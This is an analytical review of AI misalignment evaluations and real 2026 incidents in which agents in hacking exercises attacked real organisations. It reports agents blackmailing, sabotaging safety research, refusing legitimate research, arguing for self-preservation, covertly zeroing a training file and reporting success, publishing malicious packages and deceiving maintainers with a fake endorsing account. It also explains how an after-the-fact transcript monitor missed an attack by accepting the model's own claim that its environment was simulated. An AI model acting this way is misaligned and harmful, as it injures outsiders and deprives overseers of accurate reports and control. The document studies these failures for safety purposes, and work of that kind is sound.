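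In experiments without the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an agent declining similar temptations reduced this only to 15%, while examples in which the agent also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. This last result is the most reassuring because those conversations did not resemble the test, so the model could not have passed simply by learning to recognise the scenarios.

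### Whether the plot forces the outcome

Critics of the blackmail study say that its story leaves the agent little to do except blackmail the executive. The executive has a secret, the deadline is hours away, and the inbox contains little besides these two facts. A language model learns by predicting how texts continue, and the likely continuation of a story like this is that the agent uses the secret. On this view, the 96% rate measures how well a model follows a plot. The researchers conceded part of this in the study. Nolan quotes them as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives.

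In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise more broadly the research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. They compare it with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Writing that "the model wanted to survive" also risks attributing too many human traits to the model. The transcript contains a threat and some text about shutdown, and a wish to survive is one interpretation of them.

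Anthropic's later work supports the critics' explanation of the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and defaulted to the way AI systems behave in fiction. Nearly all of the models' relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character, especially stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

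The researchers reply that the study tests whether the behaviour is possible. They were looking for any situation in which a model with safety training would do something as bad as blackmail without being told to, and they found one. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic would not want its models to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario. Even if an agent sends a threat because its emails resemble the plot of a thriller, it has still sent the threat, and an attacker could fill a real inbox with similar emails. Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

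The reply is convincing on a limited point, since a handful of clear transcripts is enough to show that safety training failed in at least one situation, whatever the mechanism. But the 96% figure then means little as a frequency, and showing that misbehaviour is possible is an easy standard to meet, because a sufficiently leading story might get almost any model to misbehave. It is more useful to know how much of the plot a researcher can remove before the behaviour stops. The version in which the replacement shares the agent's goal is a step towards finding this out.

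Unrealistic plots can also make models look better than they are, since a model that notices the plot is artificial may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. Mowshowitz considers this the main argument against such plots.

### Automated auditing with Petri

Testing many variations of a plot by hand is slow because someone has to write the emails, build the tools and read the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, describing what to look for. A language model called the auditor then plans the scenario, writes the system prompt for the model under test, invents tools, plays the users and makes up the tool results. If the agent refuses or remarks that it may be in a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores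 the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception, and researchers read the worst cases. SAGE also used a model to write scenarios and play the user, but Petri's auditor can redesign the scenario during the run.

In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It also used Petri to change one element of a plot at a time. In the plot, an agent had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and the files contained evidence of company wrongdoing. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 on the whistleblowing scale and GPT-5 about 0.25. Removing the text that allowed the agent to act on its own produced the lowest or nearly the lowest score for every model in the comparison. Models also reported wrongdoing less when the company's leaders were not involved in it.

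Some models tried to blow the whistle even when the company's supposed offence was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suggests that narrative patterns may influence the models more than any consistent drive to prevent harm. This is further evidence for the critics' explanation of the blackmail results.

A Petri score depends heavily on the choice of seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every model tested, and three judges scored the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly as comparisons between models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly trigger the behaviour. For example, doubling the share of seeds about deception would raise the average deception score even if the models stayed the same.

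The same update added a filter that prompts the auditor to rewrite implausible messages. Together with more realistic seeds, the filter reduced Claude models' signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic suggested that this was because the temptation now appeared later and among more mundane material, so some agents missed it. A falling rate can therefore mean that the scenario no longer tests the behaviour.

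Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results do not depend on an AI company. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the system prompt and scaffold that the model uses in deployment.

### Research assistants inside an AI laboratory

AI companies increasingly use models for safety research, which gives a model the chance to interfere with work on its successors. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* gives examples such as weakening safety guardrails, adding subtle bugs to oversight software and poisoning training data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by extending Petri with a detailed imitation of Claude Code, supposedly in use inside Anthropic. Each scenario combines four settings.

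| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Motive for the research | A sensitive aim, such as reducing self-preservation or unjustified whistleblowing in a model, or a general one, such as improving its maths |
| Method | For example, generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor |
| Threat of replacement | The research changes the agent's own model, or a different one |
| Autonomy | The agent works alone, or helps a user |

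Sabotage means deliberately doing the task badly so that the research changes the other model less, or changes it in a direction closer to the agent's own values. The researchers count open refusals separately. The distinction matters because a team can respond to a refusal but may build on sabotaged work without knowing it.

Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. An LLM judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers judged these to be false alarms. In most of them, the agent's work was imperfect but the agent had reasonably justified it.

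Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The refusals depended mainly on the motive for the research. Some agents wrote that a model's self-preservation could be valid and worth protecting, and others that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate. This does not conflict with the blackmail study, where a threat of replacement was enough to trigger misconduct, because the models, the setting and the behaviour were all different.

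When working alone, the two models that refused most often also called the tool for reporting a completed task without having attempted the task. Souly and colleagues discuss this under refusals, which seems fair if the agent explained what it had done. But an agent that implied the work was finished would have misled the team.

Rollbacks make misbehaviour harder to count, because one scenario can have several branches with different outcomes. If an agent misbehaved in 5% of branches, and the branches were independent, an auditor that tried five branches per scenario would find misbehaviour in at least one of them in 23% of scenarios. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between misbehaviour in the last branch, in any branch and on average over branches.

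For the main scenarios, the researchers instructed the auditor to get the agent to sabotage the task sneakily. Finding no sabotage despite this effort is more informative than finding none in a passive test. However, an agent might sabotage research only when it is very unlikely to get caught, and the researchers could not see GPT-5's full reasoning. The models could also distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use when asked to.

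### The April 2026 follow-up

AISI expanded the suite to 297 scenarios, in which agents worked without human intervention. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage, even though Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. Refusal rates had been high in the previous round.

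A new test started partway through a sabotage attempt. Another model had written the beginning, including reasoning and actions, and AISI cut it off at various points. The model under test continued from there as if the earlier steps were its own. It could point out and correct the problem or carry on with the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
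| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they told the user. When the earlier text included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview presented its work misleadingly 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview did this more often.

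These rates describe what models do after sabotage has already begun. An agent could face this situation in real use if it took over another agent's unfinished work, but AISI considers this evidence less direct than the evidence from the spontaneous tests. It is also unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

### What a deliberate search finds

In their summer 2026 study, Lynch and colleagues used Petri to search for serious failures, and refined the scenarios until they found some. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent on a project to remove a model's internal representations related to introspection. In its earlier messages, the agent had objected to this, and the project lead had overruled it. In the main transcript, Gemini secretly replaced a key file with zeros, so that the training run finished normally but removed nothing, and then reported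 success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions about the run.

Lynch and colleagues then ran the fixed scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never interfered covertly in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team.

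Another scenario tests whether the agent sides with a dishonest user. A founder who is closing a startup wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 went too far in opposing the founder and used his laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop.

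These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for scenarios in which models misbehave. Suppose that a model misbehaves every time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. Its average rate is 1%, but researchers who find the one bad scenario will report 100%. Rerunning that scenario would confirm the 100% rate but would not make the scenario any more typical. The search can also make other models look safer than they are, because the researchers may not have tried the scenarios in which those models behave worst. Lynch and colleagues developed the Gemini scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

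Their study also found a weakness in automated scoring. They gave judge models transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was no. When the prompt said that answering no would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 16.7%. Stricter definitions reduced the error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the judge declined to give a label. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. A Claude judge could therefore miss misconduct by another Claude model because it shares the ethical objection that motivated the misconduct.

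### A simulated society

The AI company Emergence has built Emergence World, a simulation in which many agents live together for weeks or months, sharing resources and pursuing goals. Other tests typically last hours or days. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the simulation has more than 40 virtual environments and receives live news and weather from the internet. Some agents went on crime sprees, and some destroyed themselves. The company's researchers attribute the crimes to the time the agents had to develop distinct personalities.

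Testing that explanation would require many repetitions of the same world, some with less time or more resources. The agents in one world also influence each other, as in Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating. Crimes by dozens of agents in one world may therefore be closer to one observation than to dozens, and a few such worlds aren't enough to establish how often any model commits crimes. It is also unclear what "crime" means in these worlds. If a game-like world offers theft as a move, an agent may treat it as part of the game, and the same agent might not steal from a real company.

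## Tests that reached real people and systems by accident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in fictional hacking exercises had acted against real organisations or people.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had left a supposedly isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

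### Four incidents at Anthropic

The search began on 23 July, when Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and neither company knew. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

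In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, also from one of Irregular's exercises. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The fourth incident, which was the earliest, happened in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target machine unreachable, so it could no longer solve the exercise. It tried to end the task, but a second configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into an outside party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

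Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. It couldn't find the name, and in four runs it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked that company instead. Across these runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model wrote in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

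Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked credentials, and the agent used them to enter its owner's live database. The session timed out while the agent was preparing another package.

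The last case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's system, downloaded files and left a script for controlling the system remotely. Later it wrote that it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. It was the only model in the four incidents to stop an attack because it recognised a real target, but Anthropic's later replays of that moment suggest that luck played a part.

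### How Anthropic found them

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

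Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of its sensitivity. The wording also doesn't rule out less serious incidents. Because Claude was reading mostly Claude's transcripts, it may have accepted some of the excuses in them, as Anthropic found one of its monitors had done.

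### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. In a later review, it counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

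| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent, the one whose malicious code a maintainer refused, took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the sequence of events from AISI's technical report. The agent appears to have mistaken a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then created a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

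When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, and the second account claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent treated two unconnected developers as legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.

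AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. For example, an outsider who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI also said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers, as it usually does in its cyber tests. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it. That mistake can't explain every case, since agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still acted against outsiders.

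Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets, but AISI had not anticipated such severe behaviour. The open access and lack of filters made the attacks possible. However, 112 of the 122 runs were run under the same general policy and produced no such action, so something else must have made the difference, whether the model, the prompt or chance.

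AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, that its design choices had partly enabled them, and that it could not say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It was also unsure when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was affecting real people.

### What the agents had been told

| Agent | What it had been told | What was true | Safeguards switched off | Explicit ban on acting against outsiders |
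|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It was in a simulation with no internet access | The internet was open, the target was unreachable and the stop command did not work | Cyber safeguards used in released models | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was in a simulation with no internet access | The internet was open, and a real company had almost the same name as the target | Cyber safeguards used in released models | None |
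| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | It was in a simulation with no internet access | The internet was open, and the package registry was the real one | Cyber safeguards used in released models | None |
| Internal research model | It was in a simulation with no internet access | The internet was open, and the target had shut down | Cyber safeguards used in released models | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | To solve a cyber range; in some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that no solution within scope existed | Internet access was deliberate, and a solution within scope did exist | Developers' cyber classifiers | None |

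The models still had their safety training with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic notes that the models in its first three incidents were not "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training and which it sometimes uses in tests.

The details in the last column make these accidents harder to classify than the designed experiments. None of Anthropic's prompts defined which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Any rule the agents broke must therefore come from outside their instructions. Laws against breaking into other people's computers are a likely source. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, has also confirmed that some of the Mythos 5 agent's actions violated its terms of service.

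An agent had to be able to tell that the systems and people were real to recognise that those rules applied. In July, Anthropic argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. AISI (2026) has since published its own investigation of how alignment failures contributed to its incident.

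### Why these are case reports

The accidents of 2026 provide the same kind of evidence as a case report in medicine, which describes what happened to one patient or a few. A case report can alert doctors to a side effect that nobody thought to look for, but it can't establish how common the side effect is or prove what caused it.

These incidents are especially useful as evidence because their consequences were real, so there is no doubt about whether a simulated victim behaved realistically. In AISI's incident, a maintainer refused the malicious change despite the agent's false endorsement. In Anthropic's tests, 15 real systems installed an agent's package in under an hour.

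However, Anthropic and AISI found only 17 runs with such actions, seven at Anthropic and ten at AISI, and some of them are closely related. The four Opus 4.7 runs all depended on the same coincidence of names. At AISI, one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, which made those agents more likely to misbehave too.

AISI at least reported the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent; if they had been, a gap this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. Mythos 5 may also have happened to get more of the faulty prompts, which would account for some of the gap. The other five models took no unsanctioned action, but this is weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Even nine independent runs without unsanctioned action would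 be compatible with a true rate of 28%.

Anthropic's search totals do not yield a useful rate. The model probably had no chance to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts, so dividing the seven runs by that total gives a misleadingly small number. The 141,006 runs are a better starting point because internet access seemed possible in all of them, but many of those agents may have solved their exercise normally and had no reason to look further. The relevant denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent was stuck and had a route to the internet.

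The settings were also unusual. The agents were assigned to break into computers and worked for many hours, and in two of Anthropic's incidents the intended target had gone offline. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that both contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

There was also no control group. To find out whether the false statement about internet access mattered, someone would have to run the same exercise with a true statement and compare the results. Anthropic said a correct prompt might have changed the model's behaviour, but the incidents can't show whether it would have. AISI's 112 clean runs are not a control group either, because AISI didn't set out to vary one condition and keep the others the same.

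For the same reason, the incidents are a poor basis for comparing models. In July, Anthropic said that only its newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and cautiously added that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. The incident it found in August complicates that pattern, because the oldest of the four models, Opus 4.6, had tried to quit eight times. But Opus 4.6 knew its target was unreachable, while Opus 4.7 had one that it could attack but not solve, so nobody knows what either would have done in the other's exercise.

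Most of the published evidence comes from organisations investigating their own mistakes, so outside review is important. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans to have METR review its case.

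Readers could easily confuse that investigation with METR's review of another Anthropic document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report for August, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The review does not independently confirm Anthropic's account of the incidents.

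### Realism and containment

Internet access makes a capability test more realistic, because agents can download tools as a human attacker would. But it also lets them reach people who never agreed to take part. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic intended its tests to have no internet access at all, so it had not chosen realism over containment in this way. Its incidents point to a different danger. The more faithfully a cyber range imitates the internet, the harder it is for an agent to notice when it has reached the real one. Ranges contain realistic companies, websites and accounts, so a convincing target is not clear evidence that the agent has left the exercise. Telling the agent that it has no internet access makes the problem worse if it does have access.

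Testers can reduce some of these risks without making the exercise less realistic. They can check that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, and that the connections they believe are closed are actually closed. They can also tell the agent which systems are in scope, as clients normally do when they hire people to test their security. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A written scope would also give testers a definite rule for scoring the agent.

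Instructions alone are not enough, however. AISI's review of cheating had already found agents going beyond the limits of their tasks, and the institute now says containment should not depend on a model staying within its boundaries.

One compromise is to allow only the connections that a test needs, but a site that agents use for downloads may also accept uploads. PyPI does both, so simply putting it on a list of approved sites would not have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Testers could instead give agents a local copy of the software they are likely to need. That would be safer but less realistic, since an agent could use only what the testers had thought to copy.

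### What testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and to require testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

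Live monitoring can reveal this kind of accident sooner. AISI's agents were active against outsiders from 25 July, but the institute didn't find out until 28 July, and only because its general security monitoring picked up the Tor traffic.

Anthropic now runs monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must meet requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also added a misconfigured capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests and is working on tests that last thousands of steps.

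The company checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers used with released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's filter for dangerous autonomous actions | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Probably missed: about 1% of actions flagged | Caught | Caught: about 50% of actions during the attack flagged |

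The cyber classifiers did best, but testers can't simply leave them on. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions themselves, because these described a hacking exercise. Testers need a monitor that ignores hacking inside the exercise and reacts when an agent leaves it. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but they should do well on such cases because it built them to detect sandbox escapes.

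The monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model's reasoning pointed out the harm. A tester would therefore do better to check each transcript twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it.

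## Replays and reconstructions of those accidents

The accidents had no control group, but Anthropic still had the transcripts and models, so it could restart a run partway through, change something the model had seen and compare what happened next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports these experiments. AISI replayed its own incident in a similar way, and both organisations built new simulated exercises that recreate the accidents' conditions from the start.

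Several of the agents had written that they were in a simulation. If they had good reason to think so and would have stopped if they had known they weren't, the fault lay mostly with the people who set up the exercises. If they would have continued anyway, something was also wrong with the models.

### Four ways to investigate a run

| Method | What the researchers did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
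| Reading the written reasoning | Compared the reasons the model gave with the actions it took | A model does not write down everything that influences it |
| Asking follow-up questions | Cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human and recorded the answer | The wording of the question changes the answer, and the answer may be biased |
| Resampling edited transcripts | Changed what the model had seen, let it continue and had an LLM judge label what it did | The edits may look artificial, and the model may simply continue misconduct already in the transcript |
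| Interpreting internal activations | Used software to translate the numbers inside the model into words | The software may invent a meaning or give only a crude score |

The first two methods rely on the model giving an accurate and honest account of why it acted. Anthropic still trusts them most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Resampling seems better for testing whether a stated belief drives an action, because researchers change the evidence and measure what the model then does. Earlier misconduct in the transcript can inflate the rates, but it distorts comparisons less because every version of the transcript contains it.

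LLM judges did much of the labelling, and Anthropic's staff could not check every label. The company is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

The run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package lasted 1,881 actions. The agent reached the internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by about action 70. According to Anthropic's July report, the agent wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the system clocks showed 2026, even though that was the correct year.

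Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise a real system by showing each tool result from the run, in isolation, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

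This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the original agent was busy with a task. The original agent had also read in its instructions that it had no internet access, which was false but gave it a legitimate reason to doubt what it saw. Still, it took a wrong position on most of the results rather than merely overlooking the evidence.

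Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Signs that the internet was real had accumulated during the run, so a model that weighed the evidence fairly should have become more worried.

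The answers also changed when the software compacted the transcript, replacing the older part with a summary to save space. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real effects rose from near zero to about 40%. The model's stated view therefore depended heavily on what was in its context.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13% for ordinary answers). When it admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After a researcher challenged it for going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less and still went ahead.

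### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

In the resampling experiments, Anthropic restarted the run at action 58, when the agent was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. Some versions had added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details (certificates prove a website's identity), and others had signs of a fake one.

When replays at action 67 included signs of a real system, the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever signs it saw. At action 58, the rate was between 74% and 89% in every version. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

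These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent attacked because it believed everything was simulated, since weakening that belief should then have made the attack less common. However, writing that a target "might" be real is not the same as being convinced of it, and a plainer message did change the agent's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original route to publishing the package. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

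Mythos 5 therefore seems to have kept going unless it was nearly certain that a target was real, whereas a careful human tester would not start without being nearly certain that it was fake.

Reminders about scope worked, but their effect weakened as the agent continued. Anthropic inserted a message telling the agent to interact only with the systems named in its task. The agent stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

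A rule given at the start of a run of hundreds of turns could lose its effect in the same way. But the reminders in this experiment came after the agent had started to misbehave. A rule that the agent reads before it does anything wrong may stay effective for longer, because the agent has no earlier misconduct to continue.

### Signals inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts the model had not written down. One, a natural language autoencoder, writes a short description of a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The other, the template lens, scores how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

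Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. The template lens detected activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences about other things.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. The difference in the template lens scores is small, and the autoencoder can produce false details. The 44 cases would be more informative if we knew how often the same tool outputs "real" when a model is discussing something simulated.

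The autoencoder also described 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%) in terms such as building a justification for continuing. The model may have been rationalising, or the autoencoder may only have been summarising the text, since the model argued in those answers that the environment was simulated and usually continued.

### A stop that rarely happened again

The internal research model had stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions. It stopped attacking in only 5.5% of replays.

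Evidence about whether the target was real did have some influence on the model. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one or otherwise made the target look fake, and it always backed off when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, stating that the target was real. The original stop was therefore an unreliable response to a real signal. A model with a low chance of stopping at each decision will probably stop eventually if its decisions are fairly independent, but it may never stop if they are closely related. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

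This model had at least tested whether the internet was real. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) on the question and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

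In follow-up questions, the model always conceded at least some bias, but the question was leading. The model was told that it had accepted evidence of a simulation too readily and explained away evidence against it, then asked whether that was biased. A model inclined to agree with people might say yes regardless.

The most useful result may be that the model often gave up when it was allowed to. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When Anthropic started the replays from a later point, where the model was deliberating about the internet, it gave up in 40% of them within ten turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit but failed because its stop command was broken, so at least two of the four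 incidents might have ended early if the agents had been given a working way to quit.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic asked whether the company was a real, operating business, the model said yes in 89% of answers. But it also said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the company's system, usually explaining that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

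Anthropic then replayed the discovery of the company's website with different additions to the transcript.

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get around a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
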